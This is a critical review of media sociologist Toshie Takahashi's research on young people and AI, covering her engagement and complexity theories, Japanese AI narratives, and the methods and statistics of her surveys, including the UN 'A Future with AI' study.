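# Toshie Takahashi's research on young people, AI and robots across cultures

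## From young people's digital media to AI: the ideas behind the research

Toshie Takahashi is a media sociologist at Waseda University in Tokyo who studies how people, mostly young people, live with new technology. She first studied television and mobile phones, then social media, and since about 2016 she has studied AI and robots. According to Waseda University, her first degree was in mathematics, at Ochanomizu University. She then took a master's in sociology at the University of Tokyo and a doctorate in media and communications at the London School of Economics (LSE). She has been a professor at Waseda since 2012 and an associate fellow of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, an AI research centre at the University of Cambridge, since 2021. She has also held visiting posts at Oxford, Harvard and Columbia.

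Takahashi turned to AI in late 2016. In *Appearances*, her list of talks, the titles up to that summer are nearly all about phones, social networks and media audiences. In December she spoke in Seoul about robots, the Tokyo Olympics and the social impact of AI, and nearly all her talks since have been on these subjects. She kept her earlier theory, however. In *Human First Innovation*, a set of slides for a British-Japanese conference, Takahashi (2019) explained AI's effects on Japan with a framework that began with Tokyo families and their television sets and appeared in her 2009 book on media audiences.

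### What people do with media

Audience research is the branch of media studies that studies viewers, listeners and users. Its oldest debate is about how power is divided between media and their audiences. Effects researchers ask what media do to people, for instance whether violent programmes make children violent. In the 1940s a rival school, uses and gratifications research, began to study what people do with media. An early example is Herta Herzog's 1940 study of what listeners got out of the American radio show *Professor Quiz*. She found four kinds of appeal: the competition, the education, the chance to rate oneself and the sport of it.

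In her doctoral thesis, *Media, Audience Activity and Everyday Life*, Takahashi (2002) reviewed this history and concluded that the two sides were arguing about different things. Uses and gratifications scholars count choosing a programme as activity, while effects researchers think the choice matters little compared with the programme's influence once the set is on. Even Herzog, whom later writers place on the "active" side, thought her listeners passively absorbed whatever the show presented. So Takahashi dropped the question of whether audiences are active and asked how they engage with media in everyday life.

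Takahashi uses "engagement" to mean the many ways people take up, use, interpret, resist or ignore a medium or technology. She began with seven dimensions, including selecting, interpreting, getting involved with characters and passing news on, and had nine by the end of her fieldwork. The same person can be active in one dimension and inactive in another. Satoko, a 32-year-old mother in the thesis, had lived in New York for four years. Back in Japan, she swept the front entrance every morning before her parents-in-law called, and took care not to stand out. She also watched CNN for about an hour a day. Takahashi came to see that hour as the hidden half of Satoko's identity, which the labels "active viewer" and "passive viewer" would not capture.

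Takahashi did ethnographic fieldwork with families in greater Tokyo, visiting them for long interviews and observing them at home. To make media studies less Western, Takahashi used the Japanese word *uchi* ("inside") for a group whose members treat one another as insiders. Earlier scholars had used the word to portray Japan as one closed, uniform society. Takahashi found that people used phones and email to belong to several *uchi* at once, and moved from a strict one to an easier one when they needed relief.

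*Audience Studies: A Japanese Perspective* (Routledge, 2009) presented this approach to international readers. Takahashi's 2016 book in Japanese, whose title means "Towards the Age of Digital Wisdom", focused on young people and digital media. According to *Profile*, her own account of her career, the book draws on joint work with Oxford and Harvard and won first prize in a Japanese award for social science research on telecommunications.

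### Young people in three countries

That joint work began with a 2009–2011 comparison of young people in Japan, the United States and the United Kingdom. Takahashi's partners were Sonia Livingstone of the LSE, who had supervised her thesis, Chris Davies of Oxford and Urs Gasser of Harvard. They did fieldwork in each country and identified five themes: connectivity (staying in touch with people and information), digital literacy, participation, self-creation and risk. In a later essay based on interviews in the three countries, *Creating the Self in the Digital Age* (2016), Takahashi considers opportunity and risk together and looks for young people's identity in how they balance the two.

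Waseda University's summary of the project gives no sample sizes or results by country. Takahashi's related studies have more specific findings about Japan. Few young people uploaded their own videos during her Japanese fieldwork in 2010 and 2011, she writes on her *Youth and Media* page. She titled her 2016 talk on this "It's Now Cool to Share", so the habit seems to have changed quickly. Her 2010 ethnography of young people in Tokyo compared the American network MySpace with Mixi, a Japanese one. In the abstract that Waseda University reproduces, MySpace is about "me and them" and Mixi about "me with them", and young people move between the two sets of values. Takahashi rejected the simpler contrast between MySpace as "all about me" and Mixi as "all about us".

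Her more recent account is less subtle. In *Media and Communication in the Age of AI*, a December 2025 interview with Waseda Weekly, Takahashi says that Westerners use social media to show that they are present and contributing, while Japanese users worry about what others think of them and post carefully to avoid causing trouble or provoking an online backlash. She attributes this difference to Western individualism and Japanese collectivism. Yet her thesis set out to avoid those two labels, and the Mixi study gives good reason to. An interview for a student magazine has to be brief, but this simpler account is weaker than her earlier one. She draws the same contrast when she talks about AI.

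In 2014 Takahashi also began using questionnaires designed for international comparison. She started with EU Kids Online, a project Livingstone launched in 2006 that asks children in some 33 countries what they do on the internet and what goes wrong there. Takahashi put its questions to Japanese respondents aged 11 to 23 and conducted in-depth interviews. The questions needed updating for smartphones and social media. *The Digital Native Generation and Constant Connection* cites a 2013 government survey in which 63.3% of Japanese aged 13 to 19 owned a smartphone and 76.3% used social media. In 2015 Takahashi advised Livingstone on new questions about social media and tried them out in Japanese. In 2016, for the wider project Global Kids Online, she translated the full updated set and did fieldwork at high-school level in Tokyo.

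Asking the same questions in different countries allows researchers to compare the answers, which they cannot do with home visits in Tokyo alone. The drawback is that a questionnaire would have recorded that Satoko watched foreign news, but not why.

### The complexity model

Takahashi used ideas from complexity science to connect what happens in one living room with what happens to a country. This field studies systems whose many parts react to one another, such as cells, species, or the buyers and sellers in a market. A market price, for example, comes out of thousands of separate deals without anyone designing it, and every buyer then has to take it into account. Scientists call this process self-organisation.

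In Takahashi's version, which she now calls the complexity model of communication, the smallest part is a person with needs, beliefs and feelings that partly conflict. That person meets other people and media messages every day, and habits and a sense of self develop from this mix. As people talk, copy one another and quarrel, they form families, friendships and workplaces. A culture emerges from the contact between people and groups. Family expectations and cultural norms in turn influence the individuals who produced them.

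In the 2019 slides, Takahashi names national forces, global forces and the communication revolution as three forces from above. People's agency and their engagement with AI and robots come from below. The two meet in homes, schools, companies and cities. People can resist a pressure from above, accommodate to it because they have little power over it, or appropriate it by taking something from it for their own purposes, though most real responses mix these.

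Takahashi illustrates this with a 34-year-old woman she calls Minako. Minako and her husband watched Italian football on television, then travelled to Italy to see matches live. In Florence she was struck by the old couples and whole families in the stadium, and she came home wanting children for the first time. Japan was also in a long slump, and extra hours at work no longer brought much reward. After years in the same firm, she felt safe enough to take maternity leave. Events would have gone differently without the televised football, but it did not cause her pregnancy, and nobody could have predicted the pregnancy from it.

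This is why Takahashi wanted more than the usual model, in which a media message produces an effect on its audience. She used "self-organisation" to describe groups that change without anyone directing them, so she didn't have to choose between treating media as all-powerful and treating audiences as perfectly free. She used "edge of chaos" to describe sudden change. In complexity science, the phrase refers to the zone between order and disorder, where a system may hold together, fall apart or settle into a new form. Takahashi applies it to turning points in a person's life, to families who drift off to separate screens, and to nations. In her account, Japan went through two such transitions under foreign pressure, after 1868 and after 1945, and digital technology may bring a third. Her 2019 slides place Japan at the edge of chaos that year and show it reorganised by 2040 into "Society 5.0",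 the official Japanese vision of a society built around AI and connected devices.

Does any of this explain anything? Mostly it is a metaphor, and Takahashi said as much at the start: in the thesis she offers the model "perhaps more as a metaphor" than as mathematics or prediction. Takahashi (2016), in *Complexity Model of Communication with Computer Images*, presents it as a step towards the "human version" of complexity theory that the anthropologist Arjun Appadurai had called for. It has no equations and no measured quantities, so nothing could have told an observer in 2019 whether Japan was close to the edge of chaos or nowhere near it. She also reports that she could watch individuals and families reorganise themselves, but that at the level of culture this was difficult, if not impossible, to observe. That is a serious gap, since culture is the level at which people make claims about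 "Japan and AI". (The borrowing is loose in small things too. The thesis and the slides both credit the butterfly effect to an "Edward Lawrence"; the meteorologist was Edward Lorenz.)

The model is useful as a warning against single-cause explanations and as a reminder to look at the family, the employer and the state as well as media. But Minako's case is persuasive because Takahashi went to see her and asked her questions, and it could be described without complexity theory.

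### Self-creation and the taxi driver

Self-creation is Takahashi's term for how people make and remake themselves and their society through experience and communication. She built the concept on the work of three sociologists. John Thompson uses "self-formation" to describe how people learn who they are from media as well as from direct experience. Anthony Giddens treats "self-identity" as something a person has to maintain day by day as the world changes, and Stuart Hall treats "identification" as a process that never finishes. Takahashi chose the word "creation" because she allows people more creative freedom than Thompson does.

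In 2002 self-creation described something everybody does, including people who changed nothing, such as a Toshiba employee who modelled himself on the traditional Japanese businessman. By 2025 it had become something people ought to be good at. In the Waseda Weekly interview Takahashi calls it a core ability for turning change into opportunity, and makes it one pillar of Human First Innovation, her proposal that AI development start from human dignity and happiness. The 2019 slides show an intermediate step. She introduces self-creation there after citing the historian Yuval Noah Harari's warning of a "useless class" and his view that people will have to reinvent themselves again and again. Self-creation then leads to "smart wisdom", her successor to the digital wisdom of the 2016 book. In her account, smart wisdom emerges as people keep remaking themselves and working out their place in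 an AI society while using what the technology offers. This definition is hard to test because it gives no way to tell a person who has smart wisdom from one who lacks it.

In the Waseda Weekly interview, Takahashi gives the example of a taxi driver in a society where all cars drive themselves. She would have the driver ask "What do I really want to do?" and treat the loss of work as a chance to find a new purpose, rather than despair. With generative AI, she says, a person could become a picture-book author or a film director tomorrow.

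In terms of Takahashi's model, automation is the force from above and the driver's response is the agency from below. Resistance would mean campaigning against driverless cars, and accommodation would mean taking whatever job is left. She recommends appropriation, which here means using the technology that took the job to start another.

The obvious objection is that the driver has to pay rent while learning a new trade, which takes months or years without fares. Whether the driver can manage this depends on savings, earlier schooling, age, and whether the state pays for training or supports people in the meantime. Cheap tools do not remove the problem, because every other would-be film director can buy them too, and making a film does not guarantee a living. The word "engagement" also tends to hide a difference between media and AI, since a driver cannot switch off a fleet of driverless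 taxis the way a viewer can switch off a programme they dislike.

Takahashi does not discuss the cost of retraining in the interview, which she gave to a magazine for Waseda students, who are better placed than most to follow her advice. Her thesis comes closer to addressing the problem. Its concept of accommodation covers circumstances over which people have little power, including class, gender, family situation and powerful institutions. In her diagram of the model, the arrow for "power" is much bigger than the arrow for self-creation, because her fieldwork had shown her how strongly tradition and group membership still shaped people's lives. Her cases also suggest that circumstances matter. Ryo, who remade himself most freely and married in Rome, worked in the space industry alongside American colleagues. The older theory can therefore account for constraints such as the driver's rent,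 and the 2025 advice would be better if it drew on that theory, although neither covers who should pay for retraining.

### AI narratives and self-selected samples

An AI narrative is a story or image, in fiction, news or advertising, through which a society pictures intelligent machines. Takahashi (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence/Robots and Social Impacts*, traces Japanese AI narratives back to the 1920s. She usually contrasts *The Terminator* in the West with the friendly robots Astro Boy and Doraemon in Japan. A clearer example, from her 2019 slides, is the film robot Baymax, which Japanese posters promoted with love and friendship and American posters with action and battle.

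A self-selected sample consists of people who chose to take part. An open invitation to answer questions about AI will mostly reach people who already care about AI, and their answers may differ from those of the wider population, even if many people reply.

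## What young people in Japan said about AI and robots

In *Youth and AI* (2018), Takahashi describes her first questionnaire on the subject, given to about 200 Japanese high-school students. She designed the first part with Hiroshi Ishiguro, a roboticist famous for androids that look like real people. It covers how readily young people would adapt to holograms, virtual reality, AI, robots and brain–machine interfaces, which connect a brain to a computer. The second part covers AI's opportunities and risks. She based it on Stanford's report *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* and on "AI for Social Good", a symposium she hosted at Waseda with Harvard in March 2017. In the third part, designed to compare Japan, Italy and Australia, she asked how far respondents agreed with using robots in 11 sectors.

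Takahashi dates the survey of 200 students to 2016, but they probably answered in 2017. She can't have finished the second part before the March 2017 symposium. Her entry in Waseda University's staff database, *TAKAHASHI, Toshie*, lists a survey of 203 people aged 14 to 19 under fiscal 2017, which began that April. According to the entry, she presented the results to a communications ministry working group and at an Italy–Japan robotics workshop. Her slides for the ministry, *スマート・ウィズダム 2040* (2017) ("Smart Wisdom 2040"), are dated 7 December 2017, and she gave the workshop's keynote the next day (*Invitation to “Robotics and Sport Science” @Italy-Japan Workshop 2017*, 2017). The 203 people are very probably the same group as the 200 students, although Japanese high-school students are normally 15 to 18. The database also lists a 2016 survey of more than 300 young people, but that one was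 about "global literacy", such as interest in wars and refugees.

Takahashi reports these results for Japan:

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Humans should discuss decisions made by AI and robots | about 90% |
| Want to use AI effectively, and to consider its use and regulation with people around the world | about 70% |
| Excited about Japan's future in 2030 | about 70% |
| Want to create a world where they coexist with robots | about 50% |
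| Prefer human service in healthcare | 45% |
| Prefer human service in care of children, older people and disabled people | 40% |
| Prefer human service in education | 25% |
| Support brain chips or artificial legs to improve their abilities | 20% |

A random sample of 203 people would have a margin of error of up to about seven percentage points either way. Takahashi does not explain in either short account how she found her respondents, so the real uncertainty is larger and nobody can calculate it.

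She takes the first two results as signs of empowerment, the agency from below in her complexity model. This reads a lot into them, since few people would object to humans discussing what machines decide, and people who want a say in regulation don't necessarily have one. The 50% is more informative because about half of these teenagers did not say they wanted to create a world shared with robots, which fits badly with the idea that everyone in Japan sees robots as friends. The 20% is harder to interpret because it covers two very different operations, and a person could easily refuse a brain chip but accept a better leg.

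Takahashi says that young Japanese people agree with robot use in most of the 11 sectors, with healthcare, care and education as the exceptions. Even in those three, fewer than half preferred a human. She doesn't give the share who preferred a robot or had no preference, or any figures for the other sectors. Takahashi herself supports using robots in care, although many of the young people she asked preferred humans there. She argues that therapeutic robots such as Paro, a furry robot seal, can soothe old people without medicine and reduce the cost of looking after them.

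No results from Italy or Australia can be found, and it is unclear whether anyone in those countries answered the questions. This is the biggest gap in the early work, because only the third part could have tested whether young Japanese people like robots more than young Westerners do. Operto, of the University of Genoa, studied Italians' attitudes to robots in 2017 and 2018, but that was a separate national project, and its results cannot replace answers to the same questions.

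### The later survey and the interviews

In her March 2019 slides, Takahashi presents a survey of 354 people aged 15 to 29, with one chart on their images of AI and another on their "tendencies toward AI/Robots". The text of the slides doesn't give percentages, the survey's date or country, or how she recruited people. The 354 may or may not include the earlier 203 respondents.

In fiscal 2020 Takahashi held semi-structured interviews with 40 young Japanese people, 20 men and 20 women, aged 15 to 25. She asked what they knew about AI and could do with it, how they saw it, and what they feared and hoped for in their future work. According to Waseda University's summary, she concluded that self-creation would be the key to a human-centred AI society. The summary contains no quotations and does not report what the interviewees feared or hoped for, so readers can't check how she got from their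 answers to self-creation, a concept she had been using since 2002. The project's title describes a Japan–US comparison, but she interviewed only Japanese people. She planned to follow the interviews with an international survey with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which she had also planned the year before.

All this work predates the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so students who answered questions about AI in 2017 were not thinking of chatbots that write homework.

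### Astro Boy and the Terminator

Takahashi thinks Japanese people are more positive about AI and robots than Westerners are, partly because they grew up with Doraemon and Astro Boy rather than the Terminator. In the 2025 interview with Waseda Weekly, she repeats this explanation and adds that Japan's technological development since the war also contributes.

Takahashi's 2019 article covers the historical side of this argument, setting Japanese AI narratives since the 1920s in their social context. In a talk that April, which she summarises in *Talked on “AI Narratives and Robotics in Japan”* (2019), she concentrated on manga and television anime of the 1950s and 1960s, which she argues greatly influenced robotics in Japan today. In her account, European views tend towards dystopia, with fears of unemployment and of a divide between those who have AI and those who don't, while Japanese views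 tend towards utopia because people expect robots to help a rapidly ageing society.

She developed these ideas within Global AI Narratives, a project that her Cambridge colleagues designed with the Royal Society. She explains in *グローバルAIナラティブ（ケンブリッジ大学）* (2018) that Cambridge asked her to join, and that she spoke about Japanese and American AI narratives at a United Nations summit in Geneva in May 2018. That September she hosted the project's first East Asian workshop at Waseda, for up to 40 invited guests. The programme in *Global AI Narratives (CFI, the University of Cambridge)* (2018) has sessions on Britain, Japan and South Korea, then an exercise on "Cultural Differences between East and West about AI Images". The guests included ministry officials, a Honda engineer and Takanori Shibata, who created Paro. These people build, fund or study the technology, so the workshop can suggest ideas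 about Japanese attitudes but doesn't measure them.

In his remarks there, the Waseda computer scientist Kasahara said that in Japan robots with AI are friends who live with people and help them. He then retold the darker story of Astro Boy. A scientist builds the robot to replace a son who died in a car accident, then sells it to a circus because it doesn't grow. A second scientist rescues Astro Boy and gives him a family. Astro Boy helps humans, but he also has to fight evil robots. Kasahara added that every Japanese robot hero obeys something like the laws of robotics devised by the American writer Isaac Asimov.

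The Western examples do not fit the contrast neatly either. In the first *Terminator* film Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a machine sent to kill a woman, but in the second he plays one sent to protect her son. Takahashi illustrates the difference with posters of Baymax, a lovable robot that Americans invented, from Disney's *Big Hero 6*. The posters show what the distributors expected to sell in each country, so they are evidence about marketing and perhaps, indirectly, about audiences. The Terminator is also familiar in Japan. Takahashi used a still from *Terminator 3* in her 2017 slides for the ministry to illustrate the question of how Japan could bring order out of the edge of chaos.

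To show that stories shape attitudes, a researcher would at least have to ask people which stories they grew up with and compare fans with everyone else. None of the percentages above comes from such a comparison. Takahashi's complexity model, in which she warns against single-cause explanations, is also a good reason not to attribute too much of these attitudes to Doraemon.

### Beyond techno-orientalism?

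Takahashi knows that this kind of contrast has a bad history in techno-orientalism, the Western habit of picturing Japan, and Asia more widely, as an exotic high-tech place whose people are somehow close to machines. In *Podcast recording @CFI* (2019), she says the difference is usually explained by Christianity in the West and "techno-animism" in Japan, the idea that Japanese people readily see a spirit in machines. Critics object that techno-animism reinforces the old stereotypes, so she looks for historical, social, political and economic causes instead. She ends the abstract of her 2019 article with the hope of getting beyond techno-orientalism and the "dichotomy between the West and the Rest".

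Takahashi's explanation of Japanese attitudes to robots is a partial improvement on the religious one. The post-war economy and the ageing population can be dated and measured, and their effects can fade, whereas a religious tradition that supposedly makes all Japanese people love robots is hard to test and never seems to change. But she still contrasts a positive Japan with a negative West. A month before the podcast, her slides had the heading "West (Negative) Japan (Positive)", and she was still drawing the same contrast in 2025. The workshop's South Korean session was a chance to move beyond this two-way comparison, but the closing exercise again divided everybody into East and West.

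The obvious way out is to check whether the difference exists before explaining it.

### Is Japan positive and the West negative?

Researchers doubted the claim about robots long before Takahashi's surveys. In a 2007 comparison of 467 people from seven countries, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues found that the Japanese were less positive about robots than the stereotype suggests, and that the Americans were the most positive. About half of the respondents came from online communities for Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so the sample was partly self-selected. In "Does Japan really have robot mania?" (2009), Karl MacDorman and colleagues compared staff at one American and one Japanese university, using reaction-time tests and direct questions. The Japanese staff had more experience with robots, but both groups associated weapons more strongly with robots than with humans.

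The evidence from adults on AI goes against Takahashi. In 2024 the market researcher Ipsos interviewed more than 23,000 adults in 32 countries, about 1,000 of them in Japan, and Stanford used the results in its 2025 AI Index. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* summarises the Japanese respondents as strikingly pessimistic, though slightly less so than in 2022. Their answers resembled those in several Western countries and differed sharply from those elsewhere in Asia. The foundation also cites a 2021 study of attitudes to AI in Sweden and Japan, whose title begins "We Mostly Think Alike".

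Young people are a different matter, and here the best evidence is 日本財団's *第78回18歳意識調査「国や社会に対する意識（6カ国調査）」* (2026), a survey by the charity known in English as the Nippon Foundation. In February 2026 it questioned 1,000 people aged 17 to 19 online in each of six countries. The figures are percentages:

| | Japan | US | UK | China | South Korea | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does society more good than harm | 64.5 | 54.1 | 57.1 | 74.1 | 70.2 | 76.6 |
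| Generative AI will solve labour shortages | 68.2 | 51.5 | 56.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 | 73.7 |
| My country's future will be better | 15.6 | 30.8 | 34.0 | 54.8 | 23.5 | 61.8 |
| Have never used generative AI | 18.3 | 10.9 | 9.2 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Often use it to talk about worries or complaints | 21.8 | 14.1 | 15.6 | 20.0 | 26.4 | 15.3 |

Takahashi is half right about this age group. Young Japanese people were more positive about AI than young Americans and Britons, by 10 and 7 points. But most of the Americans and Britons were positive too, and the Japanese were the least positive of the four Asian groups. Stories about friendly Japanese robots don't explain why Indians came out on top. (Doraemon is popular in much of Asia, so one could try to rescue the explanation that way, but then it would no longer be about Japan.)

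The second row better supports her economic explanation. Young Japanese people were far more likely than Americans or Britons to expect AI to solve labour shortages, as one would expect in a country with an ageing, shrinking population. The figures were even higher in China and South Korea, where respondents also put ageing and low birth rates among their country's main problems.

The first row is hard to interpret because many respondents to the Nippon Foundation's survey also agreed with the opposite statement, that AI does more harm than good. In all six countries, the shares who agreed with each statement add up to well over 100%. In Japan, at least 63% agreed that AI does more harm, so at least a quarter of the Japanese respondents agreed with both. Many people apparently agree with whatever statement they are given. Takahashi also asked people whether they agreed or disagreed with statements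 about robots, so the same habit may have raised her figures. The foundation warns that its online respondents may not represent everyone of their age.

### Liking robots, trusting AI and hoping for better times

Some of the disagreement between these surveys arises because they asked about different things. The same person can be fond of Astro Boy, distrust chatbots and expect the Japanese economy to shrink.

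Takahashi found that about 70% of her respondents were excited about Japan in 2030. In the 2026 survey, only 15.6% of the Japanese respondents expected their country's future to be better, almost the same as two years earlier. The surveys covered different groups in different years and asked different questions, so the 2026 result doesn't prove her wrong. Her respondents were also answering questions about holograms and robots, which may have made them think of new gadgets rather than wages or pensions. The Japanese respondents in 2026 were also less pessimistic than the 15.6% suggests, since only 27.8% thought Japan would get worse, a smaller share than in the US, the UK or South Korea, and 34.2% did not know.

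The Sasakawa Peace Foundation suggests that a bleak economic outlook, low trust in institutions and little experience of using AI contribute to Japanese pessimism about it. In the data it cites, about 19% of Japanese employees use AI at work, against 30 to 55% in comparable countries. The economic explanation is plausible for adults who worry about their jobs, but less so for teenagers. Young Japanese people had the least hope for their country, yet rated AI more highly than American and British respondents did. South Korean respondents had low hopes for their country but high hopes for AI. Nagashima (2026), in *変わりゆく社会を高校生と保護者はどう受け止めているのか*, reports on a survey of Japanese high-school students and their parents. Both groups often named AI and other technology as a reason to look forward to the future, because it might solve social problems, and as a reason not to, because it might take people's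 jobs.

*人工知能の開発・利用に関するリスク認知調査* (Tanibe, 2026), a study of how the Japanese public sees the risks of AI, found that more people saw advantages than drawbacks. Yet they worried a good deal, most often about unforeseen risks, and they were more afraid that their data would leak than that companies would train AI on it. A government consumer body found in *生成ＡＩ利用者の利用実態に関するアンケート結果* (2026) that more than half of 1,442 users of generative AI in Japan trusted it, but people who distrust it are less likely to use it. Among the teenagers in the six-country survey, 77% of the Japanese thought AI could make mistakes that humans fail to notice. In all six countries, political decisions were among the three areas where respondents least wanted AI. This fits well with Takahashi's finding that 90% want humans to discuss what AI decides, and that wish is not especially Japanese.

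None of these recent surveys measures how much people like robots, so they add no direct evidence on that part of her claim to what the older studies found. The closest evidence is in the last row of the table. About a fifth of young Japanese people named talking about worries or complaints as one of their main uses of generative AI. The share was lower in the US and the UK, which could reflect Doraemon's influence in Japan, but it was higher in South Korea and nearly as high in China.

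## The United Nations survey of young people in 36 countries

Takahashi's surveys in Japan could not show whether young people elsewhere felt differently about AI. Her first results from abroad came in 2022 from "A Future with AI", a joint project of the United Nations and Waseda University that she led with Lambert Hogenhout, the UN's chief of data, analytics and emerging technologies. She announced the project on her blog on 14 December 2021, in *Launching the UN “A Future with AI” project* (Takahashi, 2021), and asked readers to encourage people aged 10 to 24 to take part. She said it aimed for a future where "human happiness takes centre stage", which is also the idea behind Human First Innovation.

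Respondents filled in an online questionnaire and could also write an essay about AI in 2050 for an "Imagination Challenge". The United Nations' web page for the project, *A Future with AI* (2022), dates the study to January–March 2022. That August, Hogenhout and Takahashi (2022) published a report, also titled *A Future with AI*, on 254 completed questionnaires and 47 essays from 36 countries. They had also drafted a joint statement from the results, which 79 participants helped refine. The study was much smaller than Project GenZAI, the survey of 10,000 people that Takahashi had announced in 2020.

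### What the respondents answered

Of the respondents, 93.2% saw AI as positive and 68% said they trusted it, although 76% did not understand how it works. Most people also trust lifts and antibiotics without understanding how they work, so this combination is less surprising than Hogenhout and Takahashi say.

About three quarters of the respondents (76.3%) said that the risks of AI are serious but that people can control them. Among specific risks, 75% ticked unemployment, 74.3% military uses, 67.2% malfunctions and 57.3% invasion of privacy. More than half also ticked dependence on AI, discrimination and government control.

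Hogenhout and Takahashi also asked what AI should never be allowed to do. The most common answer was killing people (89.6%), followed by having the same rights as humans (64%) and creating new, even more powerful AI (55%). Fewer than half of respondents wanted to rule out automatic medical decisions (48%) or care of elderly people (40%).

For everyday tasks, respondents chose between AI, a human, and the two working together:

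| Task | AI | Together | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory work | 40.4% | 55.5% | 4.1% |
| Driving cars | 18.6% | 61.9% | 19.5% |
| Surgery | 7.1% | 65.1% | 27.8% |
| Education | 6.2% | 57.7% | 36.1% |
| Care for elderly people | 2.9% | 34.6% | 62.5% |
| Childcare | 2.1% | 19.6% | 78.3% |

Delivery was the only one of the 14 tasks in the results that most respondents would give to AI alone. Most wanted humans to keep political decisions (66%) and the creation of art and culture (57.7%). The resistance to AI in care fits Takahashi's earlier survey, in which Japanese teenagers also made an exception for care. She supports care robots, so she is unlikely to have steered respondents towards this answer, which makes it one of the more believable results in both surveys.

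In the essays, Rayan, a 16-year-old from Lebanon, listed nuclear weapons, power grids and water pipelines and warned that "the more responsibility you give AI, the more dangerous it becomes". Sophia, also 16 and from Lebanon, was struggling to find a degree subject that robots would not make useless. Chukwudi, 22, from Nigeria, wanted a smart tractor that could cope with the terrain and climate of sub-Saharan Africa. Hussein, 16, from Lebanon, thought teenagers needed "a friend that never gets tired of them". Suzuka, 19, from Japan, wrote "Robots absorb carbon dioxide".

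### Reading the questionnaire against the results

Hogenhout and Takahashi printed the full questionnaire at the back of their report, and several results look weaker when read alongside the questions asked.

The 93.2% comes from a four-point scale: very negative, a bit negative, a bit positive and very positive. Respondents with mixed feelings had to choose a positive or negative answer, and the 93.2% includes those who chose "a bit positive". The question was only about AI, but Hogenhout and Takahashi describe the result as a positive view of "AI and robots". Respondents also picked up to five words from a list of 11, of which only four were clearly negative. Hogenhout and Takahashi describe the top words, which included "Future", "Innovation" and "Hope", as those that came to respondents' minds. Few teenagers would have thought of "Co-existence", another of the top words, without the list.

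The survey asked young people, "How often do you see AI around you?" About 80% were reported as interacting with AI several times a day, but someone could answer that question by thinking of a robot in a shop or a recommendation on YouTube.

The last column of the report's task table is headed "no use of AI", which a policymaker who read only the table could easily mistake for support for a ban. The column actually shows the share of respondents who preferred a human for the task, when asked to choose between AI, a human or both. For care of elderly people, 62.5% preferred a human, but only 40% said that AI should never be allowed to do the job. So at least a fifth of respondents preferred a human carer but would not forbid the use of AI.

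The figures on coexistence are inconsistent. The summary gives 75% as the share of respondents ready for a future in which humans and AI coexist, a highlighted quotation gives "more than 75%", and the main text gives about 70% (40.9% agree and 28.3% strongly agree). Hogenhout and Takahashi attribute these answers to a question about living in a highly automated world, but that question had no "agree" option. Its four options began "Great!", "It is OK", "It would scare me" and "It makes me sad". The 70% more probably belongs to a separate statement, "I want to create a world where humans and AI live together". The 75% may combine "Great!" with "It is OK", but this is a guess. If it is right, the "ready" group includes people who merely saw automation as unavoidable and weren't bothered by it.

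The same 28.3% appears as the share who want to use AI to make their dreams come true, which was the rest of the "Great!" option. The match is at least as likely to be a copying error as a coincidence between two different questions.

Respondents' plans for the future have a similar problem. Hogenhout and Takahashi write that young people are preparing for a world with AI by acquiring new skills, and that 54.8% chose skills that AI would find hard to take over. But the question was about leisure. It asked respondents to suppose that AI and robots did most of the work, told them "You will have lots of free time!" and let them choose up to three ways to spend it. Learning a uniquely human skill in your spare time is different from retraining because a machine took your job. Respondents could also answer that they would feel depressed and useless without work. The share who did would have been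 a good test of Takahashi's optimism about self-creation, but the text of the report doesn't give it.

The text also gives no figures for "robots taking over the world" or the unfair distribution of AI among countries, which were both among the nine risks on offer. Since it lists the top concerns down to 51%, both probably scored lower. The tables leave out only one of the 15 tasks in the questionnaire, the use of AI in weapons. The answers would have shown how many of those who object to AI killing people would still let soldiers use it with a human in charge.

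The questions about robots' appearance reversed the answer scale. Earlier in the questionnaire, 1 meant "disagree" and 4 meant "agree", but here 1 meant "like" and 4 meant "don't like", so inattentive respondents may have answered backwards. Hogenhout and Takahashi say that "the majority" wanted robots that look like machines, but the figure is 47.9%.

### How much of this came from the organisers?

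The wording also shaped the essays and the joint statement. Essayists who chose the topic "Bad AI" had to write their own AI principles and answer the question "Should the UN play a role?", and some thought it should. Those who chose "AI for Good" had to pick a social problem, with the UN's Sustainable Development Goals given as the example. Hogenhout and Takahashi report that the essays suggested good uses for AI in line with those goals.

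The statement has eight points. Support was almost unanimous for the first three, which are that AI is part of the future, that humans need to coexist happily with it, and that the two work well together. The others are that AI's risks are serious but controllable, that it can help with equality and the environment, that it should never kill people autonomously, and that there should be international rules both for those who design it and for the companies and governments that use it. Hogenhout and Takahashi do not say how much support these five received.

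The researchers wrote the drafts themselves, and the point about risk repeats one of their questionnaire options almost word for word. The statement is therefore a poor guide to what young people would have said unprompted, though they may sincerely agree with it. The researchers also conclude that "all participants" agree on the value of collaboration between humans and AI, although only 79 of the 254 (31%) helped to refine the text.

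### Seven people per country

If the 254 respondents were a random sample of the world's young people, the margin of error at the usual 95% level would be 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share who gave a particular answer and *n* is the number of respondents. This comes to about six percentage points either way for an answer that half of them gave, and about three for the 93.2%.

Some findings would fail even this generous test. Hogenhout and Takahashi call unemployment the greatest concern, but it led military uses by only 0.7 percentage points, or about two respondents.

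The respondents were a self-selected sample of internet users. Hogenhout and Takahashi describe them in the body of the report as early adopters who were probably interested in technology, but leave this out of the summary. The invitation would have introduced another bias, because it offered the best essayists a speaking slot at a UN conference. This would attract young people who like international discussion, which would help explain why 92.5% wanted to discuss the use and regulation of AI with people around the world.

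Self-selection could have inflated the survey's figures. If young people who trust AI were twice as likely to respond as those who don't, a population in which only 52% trusted AI would produce the survey's 68%. The same bias would turn 87% into the 93.2% who were positive. The finding that most young people like AI could therefore hold despite a fair amount of self-selection, but a slightly stronger bias would overturn the finding that most trust it.

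The sample is too small to compare countries. With 254 people in 36 countries, the average is seven per country, so one person's answer changes a country's result by 14 percentage points. The margin of error for seven randomly chosen people would be around 37 points either way. The respondents were probably not spread evenly either. Of the 18 essayists whom Hogenhout and Takahashi quote, only one is from Japan and six are from Lebanon. All six are 16 or 17, which might mean that one teacher passed on the invitation.

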